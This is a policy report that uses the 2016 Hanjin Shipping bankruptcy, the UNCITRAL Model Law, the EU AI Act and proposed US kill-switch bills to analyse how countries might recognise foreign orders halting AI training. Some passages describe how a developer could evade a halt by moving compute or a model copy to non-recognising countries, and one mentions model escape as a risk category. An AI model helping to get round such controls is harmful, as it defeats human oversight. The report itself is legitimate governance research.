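Hanjin Shipping, South Korea's largest container line, went bankrupt in 2016 with about 140 ships around the world. Its lawyers took the same Korean stay order to one foreign court after another, so the case is an unusually good test of how quickly different countries respond. In the six countries with known dates, a court gave at least some protection within five days of Hanjin's application, but Hanjin took up to four weeks to apply.

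No published study appears to measure how long recognition usually takes. Weinberg Crocco wrote in 2019 that much about Chapter 15 in practice was still unknown, and his study focuses on how judges rule. Hanjin's bankruptcy can't give us a typical figure, because it is only one case and was famous enough to make judges hurry. Its dates do help show which steps took days and which took months.

### One stay order, six courts

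On 30 August the state-run Korea Development Bank, Hanjin's main lender, withdrew its support. Hanjin applied to a court in Seoul the next day. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the judges immediately met Hanjin's chief executive, Tai-Soo Suk, and issued orders that stopped creditors from seizing Hanjin's assets and stopped Hanjin from disposing of assets or paying off its debts. On 1 September the court opened a rehabilitation proceeding, which resembles an American Chapter 11 case, and left Suk in charge of the company under court supervision. Korean courts usually take two to four weeks to decide whether to open a proceeding (Conventus Law, 2016).

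The Korean stay offered little protection abroad. Unpaid suppliers in other countries could have a ship arrested, meaning a court would detain it as security for a debt. White & Case's *Hanjin Shipping Co., Ltd* (2016) warned that a Korean moratorium alone was unlikely to be enough for a company of this size, so Suk had to apply country by country as foreign representative. On 5 September, Korea's financial regulator said Hanjin would go to court in about ten countries that week and eventually in 43, according to Toh's *Hanjin Shipping Is Trying to Stop Its Ships From Being Seized* (2016).

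| Country | Application (2016) | First protection | Days after the Korean stay | Formal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Between 1 and 5 September | 5 September | 5 | 5 September |
| Great Britain | Between 1 and 6 September | 6 September | 6 | 6 September |
| United States | 2 September | 6 September | 6 | 13 December |
| Singapore | 9 September | 9 September | 9 | Interim only, on 9 September |
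| Australia | 23 September | 23 September, for one ship | 23 | 11 November |
| Canada | 28 September | 3 October | 33 | 3 October |

The median wait for first protection, counted from the Korean stay, was seven and a half days. This figure makes the system look better than it was, because the table covers only courts that agreed to help. The table leaves out China, where Hanjin got no protection, and countries such as Germany and Spain, where Hanjin applied but the dates of any orders are unknown.

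The sources conflict over when Japan recognised the Korean proceeding. Clyde & Co's *Hanjin Shipping Court Rehabilitation* (2016) dates the Tokyo District Court's recognition and comprehensive stay to 5 September, but the Singapore judgment describes the Japanese case as still pending on 9 September. The earlier date is probably right. Seward & Kissel (2016), an American law firm writing between the US hearings of 6 and 9 September, cited Hanjin's lawyers as saying that Japan had already granted recognition. The Singapore judge was deciding an urgent application on the day it arrived, and his decision did not depend on what had happened in Tokyo.

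Britain granted recognition without a provisional stage. Thomas and Richmond (2018), in *The Collapse of Hanjin Shipping*, explain that the judge's order took the usual "extended form". Under the British version of the Model Law, recognition brings the stay that applies to a company in liquidation. The extended form adds the moratorium that protects a company in administration, the British procedure for rescuing a business. The order excluded some claims, which creditors could still pursue in England.

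Britain and the United States have both enacted the Model Law, yet formal recognition in the Hanjin case took at most five days in Britain and 102 days in the United States. The difference hardly mattered for Hanjin's ships because the American court granted provisional relief in the meantime, although its first attempt to do so failed.

### The ships outside American waters

Hanjin filed its Chapter 15 petition in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey on Friday 2 September, with an emergency request for a provisional stay. The court heard the request on Tuesday, after a holiday weekend. Judge John Sherwood later wrote in his *Decision and Order with Respect to Motion of Maritime Lienholders for Reconsideration* that thirteen Hanjin ships were outside US territorial waters at the time, loaded with cargo for customers in the United States and Canada. Hanjin's American lawyer,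 Ilana Volkov, wrote in *The Chapter 15 Case of Hanjin Shipping* (INSOL Europe, 2018) that four of them were anchored or drifting for fear of arrest.

The fear was reasonable, because American law often gives a maritime lien, a claim against the ship itself, to anyone who supplies a ship with fuel, towage or other necessary goods and services. The supplier can have the ship arrested even if its operator never signed a contract and owes nothing personally. Several suppliers, including the tugboat companies McAllister and Moran, told Sherwood that their rights were much stronger in the United States than in Korea. If the ships could enter, unload and leave, the suppliers would lose their best chance of payment. They wanted the stay denied unless Hanjin provided a bond, cash or other security.

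The suppliers raised this argument for the first time at the hearing, and Sherwood chose a compromise for the next three days. The stay would protect any ship that entered an American port, but the ship could not leave until the court had settled the dispute.

When the parties returned on 9 September, Sherwood learned that none of the ships had come in. One heading for the West Coast had turned around. For a shipping line, having a ship unable to leave port is not much better than having it arrested. Sherwood therefore dropped the restriction and told the suppliers to file their claims in Korea. The *Hanjin Greece* docked at Long Beach the next day, eight days after the petition.

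One of Sherwood's main reasons was Hanjin's lack of money. By 9 September it had enough to dock and unload four ships, so it could not have posted security for thirteen. Sherwood also pointed out that the liens only became enforceable once a ship entered American waters, so the suppliers were asking to use rights that were not yet enforceable when the Korean stay took effect. He left the *Hanjin Montevideo* outside the stay because creditors had arrested it in an American port before the Chapter 15 filing.

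Hanjin is one of the rare cases in which a judge knowingly made local businesses worse off for a foreign proceeding. The suppliers argued that under Korean law a creditor can arrest a ship only if the ship's owner owes the debt, and Hanjin had only chartered most of the ships. Sherwood accepted that they might well have better rights in the United States, and still sent them to Korea. But ruling for the suppliers would have hurt other American businesses. Retailers had goods on the ships, much of it for the holiday season, and port operators were running out of room for Hanjin's containers. A judge who received a foreign halt order would see the data centre's lawyers in court, but probably nobody representing the local people the order was meant to protect.

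Sherwood's treatment of chartered ships is more encouraging for an AI halt. Although Chapter 15 protects the debtor's property, he extended the stay to ships that Hanjin only chartered, because the claims against them came partly from Hanjin's debts and the charters were valuable rights. Each ship's protection would end with its charter. A court could apply the same reasoning to chips that a developer rents, although a halt that ended with the rental contract would be easy to escape.

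Sherwood refused the suppliers' request to reconsider. Masuda Funai's *U.S. Federal Judge Refuses to Alter Bankruptcy Orders Protecting Hanjin Shipping* (2016) reports that a higher court rejected their appeal before the end of the month. A further appeal was moot by the time it came up.

Formal recognition was much slower. On 13 September the court had still not set a hearing date. It later chose 22 November, according to CNSS's *Hanjin Shipping* (2017). Retailers, insurers and logistics companies then objected, fearing they would lose their claims if the proceeding was recognised, and Sherwood ordered Hanjin to disclose its American assets. He recognised the Korean proceeding on 13 December, a date inferred from Chiem's *Bankrupt Hanjin Lands Ch. 15 Recognition In NJ* (2016). By then the provisional stay had been in force for more than three months.

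In *The anatomy of a bankruptcy*, Miller blames Hanjin's American lawyers for taking several days to ask for proper relief, and says that Sherwood took almost two weeks to issue a stay and the other orders needed to move the cargo. But by the court's own account, the lawyers asked on the day they filed the petition, and Sherwood imposed a stay four days later and a workable one three days after that. Miller's comparison with Chapter 11 is better supported. Several lawyers thought Hanjin could have used Chapter 11, which would have brought a stay on filing.

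### Singapore, Australia and Canada

Singapore had not yet enacted the Model Law when Hanjin applied there on Friday 9 September. Ships were already waiting just outside the port limits. The judge heard the application that afternoon and granted it the same day, as he explains in *Re Taisoo Suk (as foreign representative of Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd)* (Abdullah, 2016). Hanjin's lawyers had told the port authority and some creditors about the hearing, and lawyers for both attended but had not yet received instructions.

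Abdullah had no statute to apply, so he relied on the court's inherent power to prevent injustice. He asked how closely Hanjin was connected with Korea, whether the Korean process would treat foreign creditors fairly, and whether there was any strong reason to refuse. Hanjin had its head office and directors in Korea. It had promised to treat creditors of the same class equally and to send Singapore creditors notices in English. Abdullah worried that Singapore creditors might find it hard to attend meetings in Korea and asked whether they could take part electronically, but he did not make the order conditional on this. He acknowledged that his decision "perhaps constituted a development of the common law".

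A judge who wants to help can therefore act as quickly without the Model Law as with it, but the statute makes the result easier to predict. On 5 September lawyers told Reuters that Hanjin had a good chance of defeating arrests in countries with the Model Law, but that the outcome in Singapore, Hong Kong and China was uncertain. A month later, Clyde & Co (2016) still could not say whether Hong Kong would recognise the Korean proceeding. Singapore was a very important port for Hanjin, yet Hanjin applied there a week later than in New Jersey, perhaps because its lawyers had no statute to rely on and had to construct an argument themselves.

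In Australia, Judge Jayne Jagot protected one ship, the *Hanjin Milano*, on the day Hanjin applied. A week later she extended the ban on enforcement and arrest until she could decide on recognition, and set a hearing for 11 November. Jagot (2016) writes in *Tai-Soo Suk v Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd* that Hanjin first had to announce the hearing in a Korean shipping newspaper, *The Australian* and two editions of *Lloyd's List*. The notice in *The Australian* appeared late because the court in Seoul had to approve the expense. Nobody came to the hearing to object, and Jagot recognised the proceeding 49 days after the application.

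She also let any creditor apply to change her orders on three days' notice. That seems a better safeguard than the six weeks of advertising, because it gives a creditor who comes forward late a quick hearing and costs nothing if no one does.

Canada was the slowest of the six to give any protection, mostly because Hanjin did not apply until 28 September. By then creditors had obtained arrest warrants for three ships, the *Hanjin Vienna*, the *Hanjin Marine* and the *Hanjin Scarlet*. A judge in British Columbia heard the opposed application two days later and ruled the following Monday. He largely recognised the Korean order, but Clyde & Co's *Hanjin Shipping* (2016) explains that he refused Hanjin's request to backdate it. He also left the three ships to the Federal Court, which had issued the warrants and did not have to defer to Korea. The *Vienna* and the *Scarlet* were still under arrest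 on 11 October.

Singapore made a similar exception for the *Hanjin Rome*. A creditor had seized that ship late on 29 August, two days before the Korean stay, according to MarineLink. The Singapore courts sold it for scrap in March 2017. In all three countries that made such exceptions, a creditor who arrested a ship before the local filing kept at least a chance of holding on to it. Delay therefore had lasting effects, because a later stay did not undo what creditors had already done.

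### Seizures in China

Chinese maritime courts had no duty to recognise the Korean order, so creditors with claims against a ship's registered owner, or against a charterer with full control of the ship, could still arrest it. Early reports of the seizures were unreliable. On 1 September a Korean trade group said that creditors had effectively seized about ten ships in China, but Hanjin told Fortune (2016) that the number was wrong. By 26 September, Shipping Today & Yesterday listed five ships held in China. Courts had ordered the arrest of three, and ports or terminal operators were refusing to let the other two leave. Miller puts the final number of Chinese seizures at six.

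Hanjin mostly had to pay to get its ships back. Zeng (2016) reports that it had recovered four by 11 October, three in China and one at the Panama Canal, after using cash from its parent group to settle with terminal operators and fuel suppliers. On 10 October, two of its ships called at Yangshan, near Shanghai, the first Hanjin ships to berth in China since the bankruptcy. But creditors later seized the *Hanjin China* over terminal fees of $874,620 after it unloaded in Shanghai, according to The Loadstar's *Vessels and executives arrested, a country's supply chain cut off*.

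Like the supplier in the earlier example of machines in two countries, the creditors in China and Panama used a court or a locked gate that the stay did not reach. Hanjin paid them with cash it badly needed elsewhere, while the American tugboat companies had to wait in line in Korea.

Hanjin's ships also stayed away from ports where creditors might arrest them, whereas an AI developer trying to avoid a halt would move to countries that ignored the order.

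### Where the time went

For four countries the dates are complete enough to separate Hanjin's delay from the courts'.

| Country | Korean stay to application | Application to first protection | First protection to formal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 days | 4 days | 98 days |
| Singapore | 9 days | Same day | Interim recognition only |
| Australia | 23 days | Same day, for one ship | 49 days |
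| Canada | 28 days | 5 days | Same day |
| Median | 16 days | 2 days | |

Preparing the papers took little of the time shown in the first column. Hanjin had its American petition ready in two days, with the Korean orders and a declaration from a Korean lawyer, Wan Shik Lee, attached. Lee also explained Korean law to the courts in Singapore and Australia, so Hanjin could reuse much of the work.

The larger cause was that Hanjin had to apply in each country separately. Each application needed local lawyers and evidence that met that court's rules, and someone had to decide which countries could wait. A month into the case, Norton Rose Fulbright's list of expected applications would still have been incomplete, since it ran from the United Arab Emirates and India to Chile and Bangladesh. According to Mondaq's *Hanjin Shipping* (2016), nobody had taken any step towards recognition in South Africa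 by 10 October, and creditors could still arrest a Hanjin ship there. The Model Law has no central office to receive one application and pass it to every member. Countries that wanted to recognise halt orders could create one, or at least agree on a single form. Hanjin's dates suggest that this would save more time than pressing judges to hurry.

Notice periods account for most of the wait for formal recognition in Australia, where the hearing took place 42 days after the order that set it. They account for less of the wait in the United States, where the rules require 21 days' notice but the hearing was set for 81 days after the petition. Hanjin had little reason to press for an earlier hearing because a stay was already in place.

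Objections had little effect on the speed of the first order. Creditors fought the application in Canada, but the judge still ruled within five days, with an exception for ships they had already arrested. In New Jersey, opposition led to the three days in which ships could enter but not leave, and later it probably helped to delay formal recognition. Other American cases fit this pattern, although too few have known dates to calculate a useful average. BTA Bank's uncontested petition took 26 days in 2010. Geden's liquidator filed in April 2025 and met determined opposition. Jones Day dates the court's refusal to 28 August.

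Provisional relief therefore determines whether help arrives in time, and it has become much faster. In 1985 the Swedish company Salen waited 97 days for a New York court to release its assets, while Hanjin waited four days for its first American order.

Even a prompt order may take time to change what people do. The number of Hanjin container ships that could not get into port rose from 44 on 2 September to 61 on 5 September. By late on 9 September, Japan, Britain, the United States and Singapore had all issued orders, but 92 of Hanjin's 141 ships were stuck at sea, according to Toh (2016) in *Three Hanjin Ships Are Sold As Its Terminal Edges to a 'Standstill'*. Seatrade Maritime News's timeline shows that ships only began to berth steadily in Singapore on 22 September, almost two weeks after the court protected them.

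Most of this happened because ports, tugboat operators and cargo handlers were afraid that Hanjin would not pay them, and many demanded cash in advance. A stay could stop them from seizing a ship for an old debt, but it gave Hanjin no cash for new bills. Work resumed at Busan and Incheon, Korea's main ports, on 2 September after the government said the port authorities would guarantee payment. Hanjin never found enough money, and the Seoul court declared it bankrupt on 17 February 2017.

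A halt order would depend less on others, because a data centre can stop a training run without buying fuel or hiring a tug. But its owner might hesitate for a similar reason if nobody had promised to cover the lost income.

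## 1997 to 2026: which states joined, and on what terms

Lawyers had expected Hanjin to do better in countries that had enacted the Model Law. By the end of 2016, 46 countries had done so, and by September 2026, 63 had. But neither China nor India is among them, and several states that enacted the law changed its text in ways that give a foreign representative much less help than UNCITRAL intended.

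### Sixty-three states in 29 years

In May 2026, UNCITRAL's public list of enactments included 65 jurisdictions in 62 states. There are more jurisdictions than states because Great Britain, the British Virgin Islands and Gibraltar legislated separately, as did two financial centres in the United Arab Emirates. An overview from UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, adds Armenia.

| Years | States that enacted the Model Law | Running total |
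|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 1999 | None | 0 |
| 2000 to 2004 | 7, including Japan, Mexico and South Africa | 7 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 9, including the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea | 16 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 6, including Greece, the Philippines and Chile | 22 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 31, including 17 African states at once | 53 |
| 2020 to September 2026 | 10, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia | 63 |

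By the end of 2010 the list included only 18 states and the British Virgin Islands. The jump in 2015 came mostly from OHADA, an organisation that writes common business laws for its African member states. Its 17 members joined through one uniform act, adopted in Côte d'Ivoire that September. The other 46 states joined at an average of fewer than two a year. Even the United States, which had pressed for a model law in the negotiations, took eight years to enact it.

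Most of the large economies on the list adopted the Model Law early, however. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Mexico had all done so by 2008, and Brazil followed in 2020. The Model Law therefore covered a large share of the world's business assets long before many countries had adopted it.

Large economies that have still not enacted the Model Law include China, India, Germany, France, Italy, Russia and Indonesia. Only four EU members (Greece, Poland, Romania and Slovenia) have enacted it, though the EU has its own regulation for companies based there. Atkins and Bretag write that many Asian governments want to protect their sovereignty and prefer bilateral arrangements. They add that civil-law countries can find the Model Law hard to adopt because their judges are less used to exercising discretion.

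### China, India and Malaysia

China's 2006 bankruptcy act covers cross-border insolvency in one article. Conventus Law explains that a Chinese court can recognise a foreign bankruptcy judgment after examining it, subject to reciprocity. This was the law when creditors seized Hanjin's ships in Chinese ports.

In September 2025 China published a draft revision with a separate chapter on cross-border cases, which has five articles, according to a law blog at the University of Oxford (2025). Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Insolvency 2025*, list the draft's conditions for recognition. The debtor must have its COMI in the country of the foreign proceeding, and recognition must respect Chinese law, public policy, national sovereignty, social interests and the rights of creditors in China. Reciprocity remains a condition. Fei, in *China's Evolving Cross-Border Framework*, asks whether this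 is full convergence with modified universalism or a conditional hybrid. It looks much more like a hybrid because there are so many grounds for refusal.

China's revision of its enterprise bankruptcy law is still a draft. Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026) reports that lawmakers began reviewing a second version, with refined cross-border rules, on 25 August 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which covers the session that closed on 6 November, does not include the revision among the laws it names.

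China has gone further with Hong Kong, which has its own courts and has not adopted the Model Law either. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and the Hong Kong government agreed on a pilot scheme that lets Hong Kong liquidators apply for recognition in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Xiamen.

India has a statute but no working procedure. Rajasekhar (2026), in *Cross Border Insolvency In India*, recounts how a tribunal in Mumbai refused to recognise the Dutch proceeding for Jet Airways, an Indian airline with a hub in Amsterdam, because Indian law gave it no power to do so. The appeal tribunal then encouraged the Dutch and Indian officials to negotiate a protocol, much as the two sides had in Maxwell. It let the Dutch administrator attend creditors' meetings but not vote.

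An Indian government committee proposed a version of the Model Law in 2018, but Parliament did not pass an act until 2026. The act only authorises the government to write the cross-border rules, and IBBI, the country's insolvency regulator, calls this an "enabling" framework. On 1 April, JSA's *Govt likely to unveil group and cross-border insolvency rules within 3-4 months* (2026) reported that the rules were likely within that time. Much of the act took effect on 26 May, according to Sagus Legal's *MCA Notifies 26.05.2026 As The Date On Which Certain Provisions* (2026). But as of 23 November the government had still not brought the cross-border provisions into force, according to Business Standard's *Rahul Madan set to take over as IBBI chairperson* (2026).

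Malaysia adopted the Model Law in July 2025, and Atkins and Bretag hope this will encourage its neighbours to do the same. UNCITRAL dates each enactment to when the legislature passed it, and warns that some laws take effect considerably later.

### How states changed the text

Japan and South Korea left out the automatic stay, so recognition alone would not stop the supplier in the earlier example from seizing the company's machines. The administrator has to ask for a stay and persuade the judge to grant it, even if the foreign proceeding is in the company's home country. According to Rajasekhar, both countries also limited cooperation between courts.

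Rajasekhar argues that Japan's experience shows a country can do without the automatic stay, provided its judges have clear powers and the training to use them quickly. The Tokyo District Court acted quickly for Hanjin and had granted recognition and assistance in 22 cases by March 2025. But that is about one case a year over more than two decades, which gives little idea of how the court would treat a determined local opponent. If country B followed Japan's approach for AI, its court could accept country A's halt order as genuine and then hear argument about whether to stop anything, giving the data centre owner a second chance to dispute the danger.

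Korean companies still get the automatic stay when an American court recognises their main proceedings, because American law does not require Korea to offer the same in return.

Other states require reciprocity. South Africa was one of the first three to enact the Model Law, and UNCITRAL counts it among the 63, but its statute applies only to countries that a minister designates. Atkins and Bretag report that the minister has not designated any. A foreign administrator therefore cannot use the statute and must rely on whatever help a judge will give without it.

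Mexico, Romania, Mauritius and the British Virgin Islands set a milder condition, which is that country A must itself have adopted the Model Law. An American administrator would meet this condition in Mexico, but an Indonesian one would not.

The 2018 Indian committee also recommended starting with reciprocity. Rajasekhar warns that India could not then recognise proceedings from the United States, the United Kingdom or Singapore without separate treaties. Whether that warning holds depends on which kind of reciprocity India chooses, because all three countries would pass Mexico's test.

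Governments will probably want some form of reciprocity for halt orders, since few would agree to close data centres for a country that would not do the same for them. South Africa's experience suggests that they should include countries by default. A statute could cover every country that has passed a matching law unless a minister removes it, so the system would still work if the minister did nothing.

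Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Serbia and the British Virgin Islands made a smaller change by dropping the word "manifestly" from the public-policy exception, which gives opponents more room to argue against recognition. The change may matter little where judges support the Model Law. In 2024 a Singapore court recognised the restructuring of the airline Garuda Indonesia, although Indonesia has not adopted the Model Law. Judge Sontchi held that courts should be slow to refuse recognition even without the word "manifestly", because otherwise creditors could use any minor breach as "a convenient escape route".

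At a UNCITRAL meeting in December 2025, delegates from developing countries stressed that public policy in this legal sense differs from a government's general policy, which is not a ground for refusing recognition. A halt statute would need to state that distinction, because a government trying to attract AI companies could easily see any foreign shutdown order as contrary to its policy.

Courts have also created differences that their legislatures did not intend. British courts determine a company's COMI as of the day the foreign proceeding began, American courts as of the day the petition for recognition was filed, and Australian courts as of the day of the recognition hearing. Suppose a company moves its head office out of country A two weeks after a court there opens its bankruptcy, and the administrator applies for recognition abroad a week later. A British court would probably still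 recognise a main proceeding and apply the automatic stay, while American and Australian courts might not.

In July 2025 UNCITRAL endorsed an Australian proposal to update its guide for legislators and judges, hoping to persuade them to apply the Model Law more consistently.

### Two later model laws that no state had enacted

UNCITRAL has also tried to fill gaps in the 1997 text. In *Rubin*, the case about the American business trust, the UK Supreme Court held that the Model Law does not by itself let a court enforce judgments from a foreign insolvency, such as an order to undo a payment made before the bankruptcy. UNCITRAL responded in 2018 with a model law on insolvency-related judgments. In 2019 it added a model law on enterprise groups to help courts coordinate insolvencies of related companies in different countries.

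No state had enacted either of these texts eight years after the first appeared, whereas three states had enacted the 1997 law within three years. In March 2025 a Singapore committee recommended adopting both, and on 14 May 2026 the government broadly agreed (Singapore Ministry of Law, *Acceptance of Recommendations by the Committee to Enhance Singapore's Corporate Restructuring*, 2026). In July IWIRC (2026), an association of insolvency professionals, wrote that Singapore would be the first country to adopt either.

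Part of the reason may be that courts friendly to foreign proceedings had already found another way to enforce foreign restructuring plans. IWIRC notes that Singapore's courts had used the 1997 law to enforce Garuda's restructuring plan and, in 2025, the American reorganisation plan of Terraform Labs. Singapore still wants the judgments law because it would make enforcement more certain. Countries whose courts refuse such requests need the law more, but their governments may be less interested in adopting it.

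The judgments law fits a halt order better than the 1997 law in one respect. It lets a court recognise a foreign judgment without first recognising the insolvency proceeding it came from. A halt order is also a single decision and may not belong to a larger proceeding. But the judgments law has no automatic stay, so a halt statute would have to combine it with the stay from the 1997 law.

UNCITRAL's 1997 model law did not cover corporate groups. UNCITRAL took 22 years to add a model law for them, and the first enactment of the groups law will come nearly 30 years after the 1997 law. If governments left subsidiaries out of a halt statute, a developer could exploit the gap for a long time.

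### Whether a few countries would be enough

No treaty required states to adopt the Model Law, and they did so because they expected to benefit. Atkins and Bretag report that the prospect of more foreign investment was a key reason for New Zealand's early adoption. Armenia began reviewing its insolvency law in 2021 with help from the Asian Development Bank (ADB), and passed its new code on 2 July 2026. According to ADB's *Armenia Modernizes its Insolvency Framework with Landmark New Code*, the government wanted to strengthen investor confidence. Singapore used the Model Law to attract restructuring work from abroad.

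For AI, this incentive might work the other way. Lenders have reason to prefer a country that handles foreign bankruptcies predictably, but a company building a data centre has reason to avoid a country that will shut the centre down at another government's request. Governments would therefore need to offer countries that recognise halt orders something in return, such as easier access to advanced chips.

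States would also need a faster way to join. An existing regional organisation may be able to bring in many countries at once, as OHADA did with its uniform act, although even OHADA acted 18 years after UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law. Any plan that depends on dozens of parliaments acting separately would probably take decades.

A small group of countries could start much sooner, because each enactment of the Model Law is useful even if most countries stay out. If a bankrupt company has 90 percent of its assets in countries that recognise its proceeding, the administrator can protect most of their value, and creditors can compete for only the remaining 10 percent. The same might be true of a halt order, depending on what it forbids.

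Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and the countries in the group halt it after two. The developer can rent only 10,000 similar chips outside the group. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the last month of work would take ten months. The halt would only delay the project, but it would give the group nine more months to negotiate with other countries or examine the model.

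A finished model is much harder to contain, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. The same 10,000 chips might run many copies, so a single uncooperative country could defeat an order to stop using the model. A few countries with most of the world's AI chips could do a lot to delay training, but they would have to act before the model was finished and the developer had moved a copy elsewhere.

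## 2024 to 2026: which AI halt orders could be recognised

A small group of countries could delay a training run by recognising each other's halt orders, but one of them would first need an authority that could issue one. As of December 2026, few countries have anything close to such an authority. The European Union can take an AI model off its market. Members of the US Congress have proposed emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but none of their bills has become law.

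### What the European Union can order

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats AI models separately from the products that companies build on them. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the power to intervene. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk to the EU.

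A provider that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. These powers took effect in August 2026.

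A withdrawal is much narrower than a halt order. It stops the provider from supplying the model in the EU, but the provider could keep running it for customers elsewhere. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the developer in country A were training an unreleased model in a data centre in Ireland, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw. The Commission might be able to demand that a provider pause further training of a model already on the market, as a way of reducing risk, but the Act has no explicit rule on this.

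### How one member state's ban spreads to the others

For AI systems, the finished products that people use, national authorities do most of the enforcement. Articles 79 and 81 of the Act oblige them to follow each other's restrictions unless someone objects in time, which already amounts to a recognition system for AI. Suppose the French authority concludes that a program for screening job applicants breaks the Act:

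1. The authority orders the company to fix the program, withdraw it or recall it, and gives it at most 15 working days.
2. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the program in France. It notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object.
4. If nobody objects, the law treats the French measure as justified, and every other authority must promptly take suitable measures in its own market.
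5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the French authority and the company, and decides within six months of the notification. If it upholds the ban, all member states must restrict the program. Otherwise France must lift the ban.

The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act forbids outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

| Stage | Ordinary breach | Forbidden practice |
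|---|---|---|
| Company takes corrective action | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Others object to the national ban | Up to 3 months | Up to 30 days |
| Commission decides a disputed case, counted from the notification | Up to 6 months | Up to 60 days |
| Total without an objection | About 16 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Total with an objection | About 29 weeks | About 12 weeks |

The totals leave out the original investigation, which has no fixed deadline. They are based on the 2024 text of the Act, parts of which the EU has since been revising through a package called the Digital Omnibus.

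Unlike under the Model Law, silence counts as agreement under the AI Act, so an authority cannot block a ban by doing nothing. One notification reaches every member state, whereas Hanjin's lawyers had to apply to one court after another. Each authority uses its own powers against the product, much as a court in country B applies B's own stay.

The notification must identify the system, its origin and its supply chain, describe the alleged breach, the risk and the national measure, and include the company's arguments. The last requirement would be useful for halt orders, because a court that has to act before it can hear the developer would at least have the developer's arguments in writing.

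But the procedure is far too slow for a training run. A developer three months from finishing a model could complete it before the period for objections ended. Other member states may act sooner, but nothing obliges them to. The procedure also relies on the French and Polish authorities applying the same Act, and on the Commission being able to settle their disputes. Countries A, B and C would have neither a shared law nor a body to settle disputes, so they would have to agree on a common standard of danger or, as in the Model Law, agree not to re-examine A's judgment. They could still borrow the rule on silence, with deadlines in hours or days.

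### What Congress has proposed

The American government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). A second order followed in September, together with an accord between the White House and leading AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them.

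The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Under it, the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). If an auditor raised an alarm and the company stopped a training run, that might well solve the problem. But if the company refused, a court in another country would have no official order to recognise. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

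Congress may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill passed, although most of its other measures would start 18 months later.
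- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Other members have proposed narrower "kill switch" bills. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported plans for another in the Senate, and that senators doubted any AI bill would move soon. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may have improved the odds.

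The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a possible American halt order. It covers the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious wrongdoing by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

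The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

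This order would suit a recognition law well, because a foreign judge could tell from its text what it forbids, why, and for how long. But even an uncontested Chapter 15 recognition would normally take almost half as long as a provisional order lasts, and Hanjin's took longer than a final order would last. A recognition law would therefore have to cover renewals automatically, with a duty to notify the receiving court, or the issuing authority would have to seek recognition again after each renewal.

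The July version would also have made it harder for the United States to recognise other countries' orders. It made the Secretary's power the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A federal judge asked to recognise an order from country A might conclude that a court is a federal actor. The summary includes no exception for foreign orders, so Congress would need to add one.

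China's plans are less specific. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, already let regulators suspend a service offered to the Chinese public if its provider refuses to correct violations. Like the European power, this power covers services on the market but not unreleased research models.

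### From the Model Law to a halt law

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for recognising AI halt orders, so a legislature in country B would have to draft its own law. It could set a short list of conditions, as the Model Law does, but it would have to change most of the conditions themselves.

| Question for B's court | Model Law | Possible halt law |
|---|---|---|
| What can it recognise? | A collective proceeding, under insolvency law, to reorganise or liquidate a debtor | A written, temporary order to stop training, running or copying a named model |
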